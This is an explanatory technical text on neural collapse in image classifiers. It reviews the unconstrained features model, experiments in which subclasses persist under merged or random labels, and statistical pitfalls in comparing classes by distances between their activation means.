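In a fully collapsed layer, every class is a single point and all the points are equally far apart, whatever the classes look like. But in some measurements, the images also affect the clusters. For example, two kinds of bag formed separate clusters in intermediate layers although they shared a label. Researchers have studied this conflict with a mathematical model that leaves out the images, and with experiments that change the labels but keep the images the same.

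### A model without images

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed the unconstrained features model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. It removes all layers before the penultimate one and treats each training image's activation vector as a free variable that training can move anywhere. The usual justification is that a large network can fit almost any function, so its earlier layers could place each training image wherever the final step needs it.

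Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version close to ordinary training. With $C$ classes and $n$ images per class, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c,i}-\log p_c(h_{i,c})+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

over $W$, $b$ and all the vectors $h_{i,c}$ at once. Here $p_c(h)$ is the probability that the final step gives to class $c$, and the other terms penalise large weights, activations and offsets.

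All images of a class end up with the same vector because, when $W$ and $b$ are fixed, each image of class $c$ contributes the same function of its own vector $h$, $-\log p_c(h)/Cn+\lambda_H\lVert h\rVert^2/2$. The first term is convex and the second is strictly convex, so the function has exactly one minimum, at the same vector for every image of the class. This step works for classes of any size.

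The equal angles take a little more work. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, give a short proof for one vector per class and fixed lengths. In the simplest case, the activations and final weights of class $c$ point in the same direction $u_c$, a vector of length 1. If $s$ is the product of their lengths, the loss for class $c$ is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{\,s(u_{c'}^\top u_c-1)}\Big)$$

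where $u_{c'}^\top u_c$ is the cosine between the two classes. The exponential function curves upwards, so for a given average cosine between class $c$ and the others, the loss is lowest when all these cosines are equal. The loss also curves upwards as a function of the average cosine, so the total over all classes is lowest when every class has the same average. As in the earlier calculation for the simplex ETF, this average cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. The total loss is therefore at least

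$$C\log\left(1+(C-1)e^{-sC/(C-1)}\right)$$

and only a simplex ETF reaches this value. Lu and Steinerberger also prove that the weights and activations of each class must align at the minimum, so the proof does not need to assume it.

For example, with three classes (cats, dogs and trucks) and $s=4$, the average loss is about 0.0049 if all three are 120 degrees apart. If cats and dogs are only 90 degrees apart and trucks are 135 degrees from both, the loss for trucks falls, but the losses for cats and dogs rise by more, so the average rises to about 0.0135.

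Zhu, Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed lengths with the penalties above. They proved that at any global minimum the weight vectors have equal lengths, the offsets are equal, and each activation vector is a fixed multiple of the weight vector for its class.

### The assumptions

The argument depends on several assumptions, which real networks meet to different degrees:

| Assumption | In a real network |
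|---|---|
| Each training image's vector can move independently | All images pass through the same earlier layers, so similar images tend to get similar vectors |
| Every class has the same number of images | True of CIFAR-10, but not of many other datasets |
| The layer has enough units for a simplex ETF | Usually true: ResNet-50 has 2,048 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| The loss is cross-entropy with one-hot targets | True of basic training, but some recipes soften the targets |
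| The loss penalises the squared lengths of activations and final weights | Weight decay acts on the weights of all layers and limits the activations only indirectly |
| Training reaches the global minimum | Training stops after a fixed number of epochs |

Whether collapse occurs depends on the exact form of the penalty. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied a similar model that limits the average squared lengths instead of penalizing them. They proved that this model also collapses, but not if the limit on the activations uses a measure of length other than the Euclidean one.

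Zhu, Ding and colleagues proved that their model has no local minima worse than the global minimum, where training could get stuck, provided that the layer has more units than there are classes. At any other point where the gradient vanishes, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes. They also trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three optimisation algorithms. All three produced collapse, though the networks differed noticeably in test accuracy.

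### Cats as far from dogs as from trucks

The model uses only the label of each image. If cats, dogs and trucks are three of ten equally large classes, the model places each pair of them about 96 degrees apart, no matter how similar cats and dogs look. It predicts the same angles if the labels are assigned at random.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues fixed the final weights of networks as a simplex ETF before training and let the networks learn only the earlier layers and the offsets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were as accurate as ordinary ones. Classifiers for these datasets therefore do not need to keep similar classes close together in the final weights.

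The fixed weights also lined up with individual units. For ten classes, class $c$ had a weight of about 0.95 on unit $c$, about −0.11 on each of nine other units, and zero on the rest. If the centred class means align with these weights, as neural collapse predicts, each class has its own unit. A network can apparently learn a nearly one-hot code without losing accuracy, but this does not mean that ordinary training would align classes with individual units.

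### Random labels

Zhu, Ding and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained ResNet18 and four-layer fully connected networks of different widths. The wider networks had lower training error and came closer to collapse, in both the spread within classes and the angles between classes. Networks that were wide enough memorised all the labels.

This is good evidence that tight clusters do not require the images in a class to have anything in common. It is weaker evidence about angles, because each random class contains roughly the same mixture of cats, dogs and trucks, which makes all pairs of classes about equally similar. Even a network that placed similar classes close together would not be expected to place any one pair closer than the rest. Testing the prediction about angles requires some pairs of classes to be more alike than others.

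### CIFAR-10 with merged and split classes

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes in pairs to make five classes. They chose the pairs by position in the class list, which is mostly unrelated to what the images show. Aeroplanes and dogs, for example, became one class. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels for 350 epochs and then looked for the original ten classes in the penultimate layer.

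The network showed neural collapse by the usual measures: the spread within the five merged classes shrank, and their means approached a simplex ETF. But the activations for a merged class did not all converge on the same point. For instance, the average squared distance between two aeroplanes remained smaller than between an aeroplane and a dog from the same merged class. The original classes became visible early in training, before the merged classes had contracted, and were still distinguishable after 1,000 epochs.

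To measure how much of the original class structure remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations for each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a linear probe on the full activation vectors, using these clusters as labels. The probe was over 93% accurate on the original CIFAR-10 test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

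The procedure requires specifying in advance that each merged class contains two original ones. It also doesn't identify which cluster corresponds to which original class, so Yang and colleagues tried every matching and kept the best. Choosing the best matching cannot explain the result, because clusters unrelated to the original classes would still give an accuracy of only about 50%. The exaggeration of clusters by t-SNE cannot explain it either, because the probe classified new images from their full vectors.

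They also did the reverse, splitting each class at random into two to give 20 labels. The two halves of the cat class contain the same kind of image, but under the unconstrained features model they should be as far apart as cats and trucks. Early in training, the images formed ten clusters, one for each original class. Later they separated into 20, but the two halves of each original class stayed closer to each other than to the rest. This contradicts the prediction of equal distances more directly than the merged-class result does, because here the network had fitted the labels and similar classes were still closer together.

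The results depend on the network and the training settings. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but a VGG network did not separate the original classes within a merged class at any stage. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. They trained ResNet-18 with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some combinations preserved the original classes better than others.

### Related and unrelated subclasses

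Ordinary labels usually group similar things, unlike a label that merges aeroplanes with dogs, so Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes. The original classes separated less clearly. In the t-SNE plots, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When Yang and colleagues instead formed the 20 groups at random, the original classes separated much better.

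In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) made a similar comparison with larger images. They used BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that arrange ImageNet classes in a hierarchy based on visual similarity. In their version of the entity-13 benchmark, each of 13 broad classes contains four ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on only the broad labels, then clustered held-out images within each broad class without using the finer labels.

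Their main score was adjusted mutual information, which measures how well the clusters match the true subclasses, corrected for chance agreement. It was low but above zero throughout both networks. They then reassigned the subclasses to the 13 broad classes at random and trained new networks. The scores rose substantially, and the largest increases were mostly near the end of the network.

Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that the network finds the simplest way to predict each broad class. If its subclasses share visible features, detecting those features may be enough. Subclasses grouped at random have few features in common, so the network may have to recognise each one separately and combine the results. This would explain why the subclasses that resemble each other least are the easiest to tell apart after the network is trained to give them the same label.

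The improvement in VGG-16 seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' negative result for VGG. But the experiments differed in more than architecture. They used different images, and Nguyen and Kornblith clustered held-out images, whose activations collapse less than those of training images. VGG may therefore not be a general exception.

Vision Transformers separated the subclasses less well than ResNets of similar accuracy, and training with squared error instead of cross-entropy lowered the scores in the last few layers. When Nguyen and Kornblith repeated the training with the same settings, the scores were similar but the assignment of images to clusters varied a lot. The clusters a study finds within a class may therefore partly depend on the training run.

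### Softer targets

Label smoothing keeps the same classes but replaces the 1 in a one-hot target with $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ and each 0 with $\alpha/C$. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct score exceeds every other score by $\log(0.91/0.01)$, or about 4.5. With one-hot targets, no finite difference minimizes the loss, and once all the wrong classes have very low probabilities, making their scores equal barely affects it.

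Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined how label smoothing affects activations in the penultimate layer. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet, they chose three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through those classes' weight vectors. With one-hot targets, the classes formed broad clusters. With label smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and usually lay at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy hardly changed (80.9% on ImageNet with either kind of target).

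The result was different for two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With one-hot targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and some poodle images were nearer to the tench cluster than others. With label smoothing, the poodles formed an arc in which every image was about equally far from the tench cluster. The two breeds were still hard to separate, even among the training images, so label smoothing did not remove all the similarity between them.

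The plots show only the plane through the weights for the three classes, so they cannot show how much the images vary in other directions. An experiment with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", provides separate evidence that label smoothing loses information. On MNIST, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Müller and colleagues attribute the student's higher error to the loss of information about how much each image resembles the other classes. The teachers also differed in that only the one without label smoothing used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

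Later work largely confirms the effect of label smoothing on clusters. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) repeated the plots with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reported that smoothing also moved similar classes further apart. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) found that the distances between class centres on FashionMNIST were unequal with one-hot targets but equal with label smoothing. Label smoothing therefore seems to bring networks closer to the equal spacing that the unconstrained features model predicts for one-hot targets.

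Label smoothing may also make single units more selective. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) counted how often each penultimate unit was active for each digit in MNIST. In a network trained with label smoothing, most units were active mainly for one digit. The arrangement of the class means alone would not produce this, because it does not favour any particular axes. It is unclear whether the result extends beyond this small task.

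### Unequal class sizes

The symmetry between classes breaks down if some have many more images than others. Fang and colleagues used their model to study datasets with large "majority" classes and small "minority" classes. They found that images of the same class should still share one vector under mild conditions, but the angles between classes become unequal. As the ratio $R$ of majority to minority class size grows, the weight vectors of the minority classes move closer together. Above a certain finite ratio, they merge into a single vector, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse.

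Minority classes can merge because the majority classes contribute most of the loss. Moving the majority classes' weight vectors further apart lowers the total loss, even if it raises the loss on the minority classes. When two minority classes have the same weight vector, the same activation vector is best for both, so in the model their images form one cluster. The network then gives the two classes equal probabilities for every image and cannot tell them apart even on the training set.

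Fang and colleagues found this effect in the model before looking for it in real networks. They trained VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with three, five or seven majority classes, and reduced the number of images in the remaining classes. When $R$ was large enough, the angles between the minority weight vectors fell to zero and their lengths became equal. For a VGG13 with seven majority classes, the model also quite accurately predicted the ratio at which this happened.

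Another experiment used only five or six images in each minority class and increased the size of the majority classes. At $R=1{,}000$, test accuracy on the minority classes had fallen, although their training images were the same. This strongly supports the model, which predicted the effect from class sizes alone before anyone had reported it. The effect also shows that classes with different labels don't always form separate clusters.

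### Small differences after collapse

The experiments of Yang and colleagues do not contradict the mathematics of the unconstrained features model, since real networks do not meet all of its assumptions. Collapse measures can also be close to zero while clear subclasses remain. Suppose a layer has one unit and training has merged dogs with aeroplanes and cats with ships:

| Original class | Merged class | Average activation |
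|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.00 |
| Aeroplane | 1 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 2 | 1.00 |
| Ship | 2 | 1.02 |

If the activations in each original class have a standard deviation of 0.001, the variance within the merged classes is about 0.0001 and the variance between them is 0.25. The variability measure from the previous section is then only about 0.0002. Yet a linear readout could separate dogs from aeroplanes almost perfectly, because a boundary at 0.01 lies ten standard deviations from the mean of each. The measure is small because the spread within each merged class is small compared with the distance between merged classes, but most of that spread is the gap between the original classes, which the readout can use.

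The other explanation is that training stops before reaching the minimum. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies how the unconstrained features model approaches collapse under cross-entropy without any penalty on lengths. The changes in the weights and activations depend on the difference between the predicted and target probabilities. As the scores grow, this difference shrinks exponentially, and so does the speed of training.

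Garrod and colleagues proved that the model always converges to collapse from certain special starting weights when the number of classes is a power of two. But from some starts, it stays near a different arrangement for arbitrarily long, and with eight or more classes, it can move away from collapse at first. They showed that these problems tend not to occur with the small random starting weights used in practice. Still, even though the vectors in this model can move freely, a finite training run may not come close to collapse.

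In a real network, the earlier layers slow the process further. To merge aeroplanes and dogs completely, these layers would have to remove every difference between the two kinds of image, but doing so barely lowers the loss once both are classified correctly. It is still unknown whether the subclasses would disappear after much longer training. They were still visible after 1,000 epochs, which is consistent with either merging slowly or never merging.

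### Theories that include the images

Yang and colleagues proved that subclasses can stay separate in a simple network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four groups of random points around well-separated centres, and each of the two labels covers two groups. After a certain number of training steps, the activation vectors of two inputs from the same group are much closer together than those of two inputs from different groups with the same label. This happens because the hidden units' weights align more with the group centres than with the random variation of single inputs. The theorem requires far more input dimensions than training examples and applies to a particular stage of training, not to the limit of infinite training.

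In simulations with a similar network, the subclasses were more distinct when the inputs had more dimensions or the network had more hidden units. They were less distinct when the centres of the merged groups were close together, which matches the results for bicycles and motorcycles.

More recently, theorists have studied which properties of the images lead to collapse. Wu and Mondelli object that the unconstrained features model neglects the data distribution, and so cannot explain how collapse on training images relates to errors on new ones. Their three-layer network takes the inputs into account. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) considers orthogonally separable data, in which the inner product of two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and zero or negative otherwise. A class made up of aeroplanes and dogs would be unlikely to meet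 this condition.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality result from free vectors to entire deep networks. If the best possible network is collapsed, subclasses that remain in practice are more likely to be a sign of incomplete training, at least in networks that meet the paper's assumptions.

The images could also matter more when a layer has too few units for a simplex ETF. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) studies layers with at least two more classes than dimensions, but no more than twice as many. In the best arrangement, the classes divide into several smaller simplices at right angles. These are either nearly equal in size or consist of one large simplex and several pairs of opposite points. For example, six classes in four dimensions could form two triangles, with classes 120 degrees apart within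 a triangle and 90 degrees apart across triangles. The loss in this model doesn't depend on which classes share a triangle, so in a real network the similarity between images could determine which ones do.

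## Comparing classes by summary statistics

One can compare the classes in a layer by computing a few statistics for each class, such as the mean and covariance of its activations, and comparing these for every pair of classes. This can indicate, for example, whether the layer places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. The calculation is short, but it can easily suggest similarities or differences that do not exist in the layer.

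### From images to a class-by-class matrix

The first step is to choose a layer and run held-out images of every class through the network. Training images are less suitable because their activations may have collapsed. Averaging each channel over its positions gives one activation vector per image. The mean of these vectors over the $n_c$ images of class $c$, written $m_c$, estimates the true class mean $\mu_c$.

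The next steps are to subtract the overall mean from each class mean, choose a distance measure and compute it for every pair of classes. This gives a matrix with one row and one column per class, and with ten classes it covers 45 different pairs. Finally, a statistical test has to show that the pattern in the matrix is unlikely to be due to chance.

Three measures are common. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two means:

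$$d_E(a,b)=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert$$

Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\mu_a^\top\mu_b}{\lVert\mu_a\rVert\,\lVert\mu_b\rVert}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures the gap between two means relative to the spread within classes:

$$d_M(a,b)=\sqrt{(\mu_a-\mu_b)^\top\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(\mu_a-\mu_b)}$$

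With a single unit, this is the difference between the means divided by the within-class standard deviation.

Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance can rank the same pairs of classes in opposite orders. Suppose that images of every class have a standard deviation of 30 on the first of two units and 0.1 on the second. The means of classes A and B differ by 1 on the second unit, while those of A and C differ by 10 on the first. By Euclidean distance, C is ten times as far from A as B is. The Mahalanobis distance is 10 between A and B but only 0.33 between A and C. The Mahalanobis distances better reflect the overlap between classes, since the activations for A and B hardly overlap and those for A and C overlap almost completely.

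The Mahalanobis distance also stays the same when every activation vector $h$ is multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, a change that the final weights can undo without affecting any class score. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity generally change. However, the Mahalanobis distance requires $\Sigma_W$ to be invertible. When estimated from $n$ images in $C$ classes, $\Sigma_W$ has rank at most $n-C$, so a layer of 2,048 units needs well over 2,048 images. With fewer, one has to adjust the covariance or reduce the number of dimensions first, and the distances depend on how one does this.

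### The baseline for cosine similarity

Many layers set negative values to zero, so their class means contain only positive numbers and zeros. Such vectors all point in broadly the same direction. Suppose three classes have these means:

| Class | Mean | Mean after centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1.33, −0.67, −0.67) |
| B | (10, 0, 2, 0) | (0, −0.67, 1.33, −0.67) |
| C | (10, 0, 0, 2) | (0, −0.67, −0.67, 1.33) |

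The raw cosine between any two of the three class means is $100/104$, or about 0.96, which suggests that they are nearly identical. But the first unit has the same average for every class, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Subtracting the overall mean, (10, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67), changes the cosine to $-0.5$. The centred means form a simplex ETF, so their directions are as far apart as those of three centred means can be.

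When the centred class means have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is the simplex ETF value of $-1/(C-1)$, or about $-0.11$ for ten classes. A pair with a cosine of zero is therefore slightly more similar than average.

Centring also makes each entry depend on which other classes are in the comparison. Adding a fourth class with mean (0,0,0,0) moves the overall mean to (7.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and raises the centred cosine between A and B from $-0.5$ to 0.56. Neither A nor B has changed, but they look alike in contrast to the new class. Studies with different sets of classes may therefore report different cosines for the same pair. Centring does not affect Euclidean distances, because subtracting the same vector from two means leaves the distance between them unchanged.

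### Distances between estimated means

A mean calculated from a limited number of images contains an error, and these errors make classes look further apart than they are. Let $S_a$ be the covariance of class $a$ alone. The error in $m_a$ has an expected squared length of $\operatorname{tr}(S_a)/n_a$, where the trace adds up the variances of all units. The errors for two classes are independent, so on average

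$$\lVert m_a-m_b\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_a)}{n_a}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_b)}{n_b}$$

Each unit contributes a small error, but a layer has thousands of units. With 2,048 units of variance 1 and 50 images per class, the two extra terms add 81.9 to the squared distance, so two identical classes appear about 9 apart. Two classes whose true means are 3 apart would appear about 9.5 apart, which is hard to distinguish from no difference.

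Unequal class sizes make this worse. If one class has only 10 images and the others have 50, its measured distance from each of them is almost 16 even when they all have the same distribution. A class whose images vary a lot also appears further from all others. Either effect can make a class look isolated when it is not. The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. With a known covariance, the extra terms in the squared distance become the number of units divided by $n_a$ and by $n_b$, which again add up to 81.9 for two classes of 50 images.

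Split-half comparison shows how large the error is by randomly dividing each class into two halves and measuring the distance between their means. In the example, the means of two 25-image halves would be about 12.8 apart. If the means of halves from different classes are no further apart than that, the data show no difference between the classes.

A cross-validated distance removes the error on average. It calculates the difference between the two classes separately in each half of the data and multiplies the results:

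$$\hat d^{\,2}=(m_a^{(1)}-m_b^{(1)})^\top(m_a^{(2)}-m_b^{(2)})$$

An ordinary squared distance multiplies the error by itself, which always gives a positive number. Here the errors come from different images, so their products are as often negative as positive and average to zero. For two identical classes in the example, the estimate would typically lie within about 3.6 of zero, if the units vary independently. Single estimates can be negative, unlike a real squared distance, and this is necessary for the average to be right. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable. Near-duplicate images must stay in the same half, or the errors in the two halves will no longer be independent.

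### Comparing whole matrices

Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two such matrices instead of comparing activations directly. It correlates the entries above the diagonal of one matrix with the corresponding entries of the other, often using a rank correlation. The matrices can come from layers with different numbers of units, and one need not come from a network. For example, *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare networks' error patterns on CIFAR-10 with the confusions of people who sorted the same kind of images.

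The usual tests overstate the significance of a correlation here because each class appears in several pairs. In a ten-class matrix, one badly estimated mean affects nine of the 45 entries. A permutation test accounts for this by repeatedly shuffling the class names in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculating the correlation each time. The two matrices should also come from different images where possible, because errors in shared images can make them agree.

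A test with very few classes cannot be convincing. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compares penultimate-layer activations for 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, both trained on ImageNet. By Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance, cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. That is the expected order, but three classes form only three pairs, so cats and dogs would be the closest pair by chance one time in three. The second network adds little independent evidence because it was trained on the same images. The Mahalanobis result also depends on some adjustment of the covariance, because 300 images are too few to determine it for 2,048 units.

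### Vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10

A matrix for all ten CIFAR-10 classes is more informative. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network with three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels, followed by a hidden layer of 256 units and the class scores. It classified 84.7% of test images correctly. They averaged each channel over its positions and over the images of each class, using 10,000 test images, and computed cosine similarities in the third convolutional layer:

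| Pairs | Average cosine | Most extreme pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 0.86 | Automobile and truck, 0.92 |
| Two animals | 0.85 | Cat and dog, 0.97 |
| A vehicle and an animal | 0.72 | Aeroplane and frog, 0.59 |

The paper's text describes the vectors compared in this matrix as selectivity vectors, but the caption describes them as class means. The caption is more plausible because, by the paper's formula, a unit's selectivity score is the same for every class. Each class's selectivity vector would therefore be identical, and every cosine would be 1.

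Chouman and colleagues do not mention centring, and the activations in this layer cannot be negative, so even the value of 0.72 does not show that aeroplanes resemble frogs. As a rough correction, if all ten means had equal lengths and every pair had exactly the average cosine of its group, centring would give about 0.37 for two vehicles, 0.16 for two animals and $-0.40$ for a vehicle and an animal, against a baseline of $-0.11$. The two groups would still be visible, and the contrast between them would be much larger.

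With about 1,000 images per class and only 128 units, noise is unlikely to explain the pattern. A permutation test could compare the gap between the two groups with the gaps for the 209 other ways to divide ten classes into four and six. The labels don't indicate which classes are vehicles and which are animals, so the grouping must come from the images. But it may not depend on training. Average colour alone might separate some vehicles from some animals, since aeroplanes and ships often have blue backgrounds. Computing the same matrix for an untrained network would show how much training adds to the pattern.

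### Class similarity and confusions

One would expect a network to often confuse classes with similar means. A matrix comparing class means can predict these confusions only to the extent that neural collapse is incomplete, at least on the images used to compute the matrix. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that under full collapse, the symmetric arrangement of class means and final weights gives no systematic preference for confusing particular pairs. Every pair of classes then has the same entry in the matrix, so the matrix cannot predict which errors are common.

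Chouman and colleagues compare their matrix with a different kind of error. They chose the units most associated with a target class, multiplied their activations by 10 to 100 and counted how often the network's answer changed to that class. They report that failures to change the answer were concentrated within the vehicle and animal groups, matching the two blocks in the matrix. Their averages only partly support this. Attempts to change a vehicle into an animal succeeded 78% of the time and attempts within a group about 50%, but attempts to change an animal into a vehicle succeeded only 36% of the time. A symmetric similarity matrix cannot explain why one direction is so much harder. The results of such large interventions are also weak evidence of which photographs the unaltered network misclassifies.

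In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) examined ordinary errors more directly. They trained six networks, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared each pair of classes by the cosine similarity of their final weight vectors, which, unlike class means, require no images. One matrix held these similarities, a second recorded how often the network confused each pair, and a third recorded how close the two classes are in WordNet.

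For each wrong answer, they also ranked all classes by similarity to the correct one and noted the rank of the predicted class. A rank near the top means the network confused classes it represents as similar. They followed these measures through 400 epochs and concluded that the networks "improve mistakes with time". Agreement between the weight matrix and WordNet rose quickly in the first epochs. The similarity of each class to its nearest neighbours peaked after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and 40 in Vision Transformers, then declined as the network separated related classes.

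Two features of the method make high agreement less surprising. The difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$(w_a-w_b)^\top h+b_a-b_b$$

so classes with similar weights get similar scores for every image, apart from a constant. A link between the final weights and confusions is therefore partly built into the network. In addition, Filus and Żarski compare whole matrices by cosine similarity after rescaling their entries to lie between 0 and 1. This repeats the problem of uncentred class means. Two unrelated matrices with entries spread evenly over that range would have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas an ordinary correlation would be near zero. The changes during training are easier to interpret than the absolute values.

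*Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) applies class similarity to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The method penalises a candidate class more if it is less similar to the network's first answer. Similarities taken from the network's own activations worked better than treating all other classes alike, while random similarities made performance worse. This is indirect evidence that the matrix contains useful information about which alternatives are plausible, although it is not a count of confusions.

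These results support a connection between class similarity and errors, but mostly for the final weights and the layers near them. A direct test for an intermediate layer would compute class means from one set of images and count confusions in another. It would also have to combine the two error counts for each pair of classes, such as cats mistaken for dogs and dogs mistaken for cats, because these counts usually differ while the pair has only one distance.

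### Covariance and Fréchet distance

Means can miss differences between classes. If one class has values of −1 and 1 on a unit and another has −3 and 3, both means are zero, but an image with a value of 3 belongs to the second class. The mean may be an especially poor summary in early layers. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compared two measures of the distance between classes in a network by how well they preserved the WordNet hierarchy. The distance between class means did better in late layers, while a measure of how well the images of two classes cover each other did better in early layers.

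The simplest extension is to compare the covariance matrices of the classes. Ponde and colleagues do this with the measure

$$\tilde F=\frac{\lVert S_a-S_b\rVert_F}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert S_a\rVert_F+\lVert S_b\rVert_F\right)}$$

which is zero if the two classes have identical covariances. They first reduced the activations to 50 principal components, then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see how large the measure becomes by chance. They applied this test only to language models, but one of their results is a useful warning for image classifiers too. Two groups of 100 sentences had an $\tilde F$ of 0.49, which sounds substantial, yet 13% of the random groupings produced a value at least as high.

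The Fréchet distance combines means and covariances in one number:

$$d_F^2=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(S_a+S_b-2\left(S_a^{1/2}S_bS_a^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet distance is best known from the Fréchet Inception Distance, which researchers use to compare generated images with real ones. For a single unit, the squared distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the example above, the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, so the distance is 2.

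Small samples distort the Fréchet distance even more than the distance between means. With 50 images per class, each estimated covariance has nonzero variance along only 49 of 2,048 directions, and the directions for two classes hardly overlap. By a rough calculation, two identical classes with unit variance would have an estimated Fréchet distance of about 60, while the distance between their estimated means would be about 9. Comparing classes therefore requires many images, fewer dimensions, or at least a baseline from random groups of the same size.

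### Correlation graphs and silent units

Classes can also be compared by which units vary together, regardless of how much they vary. *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) builds a graph for each class, with one node per unit. The weight of the link between two units is the absolute value of their correlation across the images of that class. The idea comes from brain imaging, where such graphs describe which regions are active together.

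The method summarises a graph by removing all links below a threshold, raising the threshold step by step, and recording the link weights at which the graph splits into more pieces. Suppose three units have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Removing the weakest link leaves all three connected. The graph splits when the threshold passes 0.6 and again when it passes 0.9, so its summary is (0.6, 0.9). The distance between two classes is the mean squared difference between their sorted summaries, so a class with the summary (0.8, 0.9) is at distance 0.02 from this one. The summary does not record which units are linked, so two classes can have distance zero even if their strong correlations involve different units.

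Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each, using squared error, and repeated the training with ten random starts. They built the graphs from training images. To measure variability within a class, they divided its images at random into two halves, built a graph from each and calculated the distance between them. Dividing this by the distance between graphs of different classes gives a ratio that plays the same role as the NC1 measure. In the last hidden layer, the two measures moved in opposite directions between the start and the end of training:

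| Data | NC1 measure | Graph ratio | Silent units for an average class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.01 → 0.72 | 19% → 26% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 21% → 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 0.03 → 0.63 | 14% → 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 20% → 56% |

This does not contradict neural collapse, which concerns how much the images of a class vary, because the graphs describe only the pattern of the remaining variation. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so shrinking every deviation from the class mean to a hundredth of its size would divide the within-class covariance by 10,000 and leave every correlation unchanged. A high ratio means that the pattern differs between two random halves of the same class almost as much as between classes. One possible reason is that some units respond to only a few images of a class, so their correlations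 depend on which half contains those images.

The distances between graphs of different classes also increased late in training, by amounts that varied widely between pairs. Much of this increase came from silent units, which have an activation of zero for every training image in a class. By the end of training, 24% to 56% of units in the last hidden layer were silent for an average class. A silent unit's correlations are undefined because its activation does not vary. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set these correlations to zero, so a class with more silent units has more zeros in its summary. The difference in the number of silent units between two classes had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 with their graph distance.

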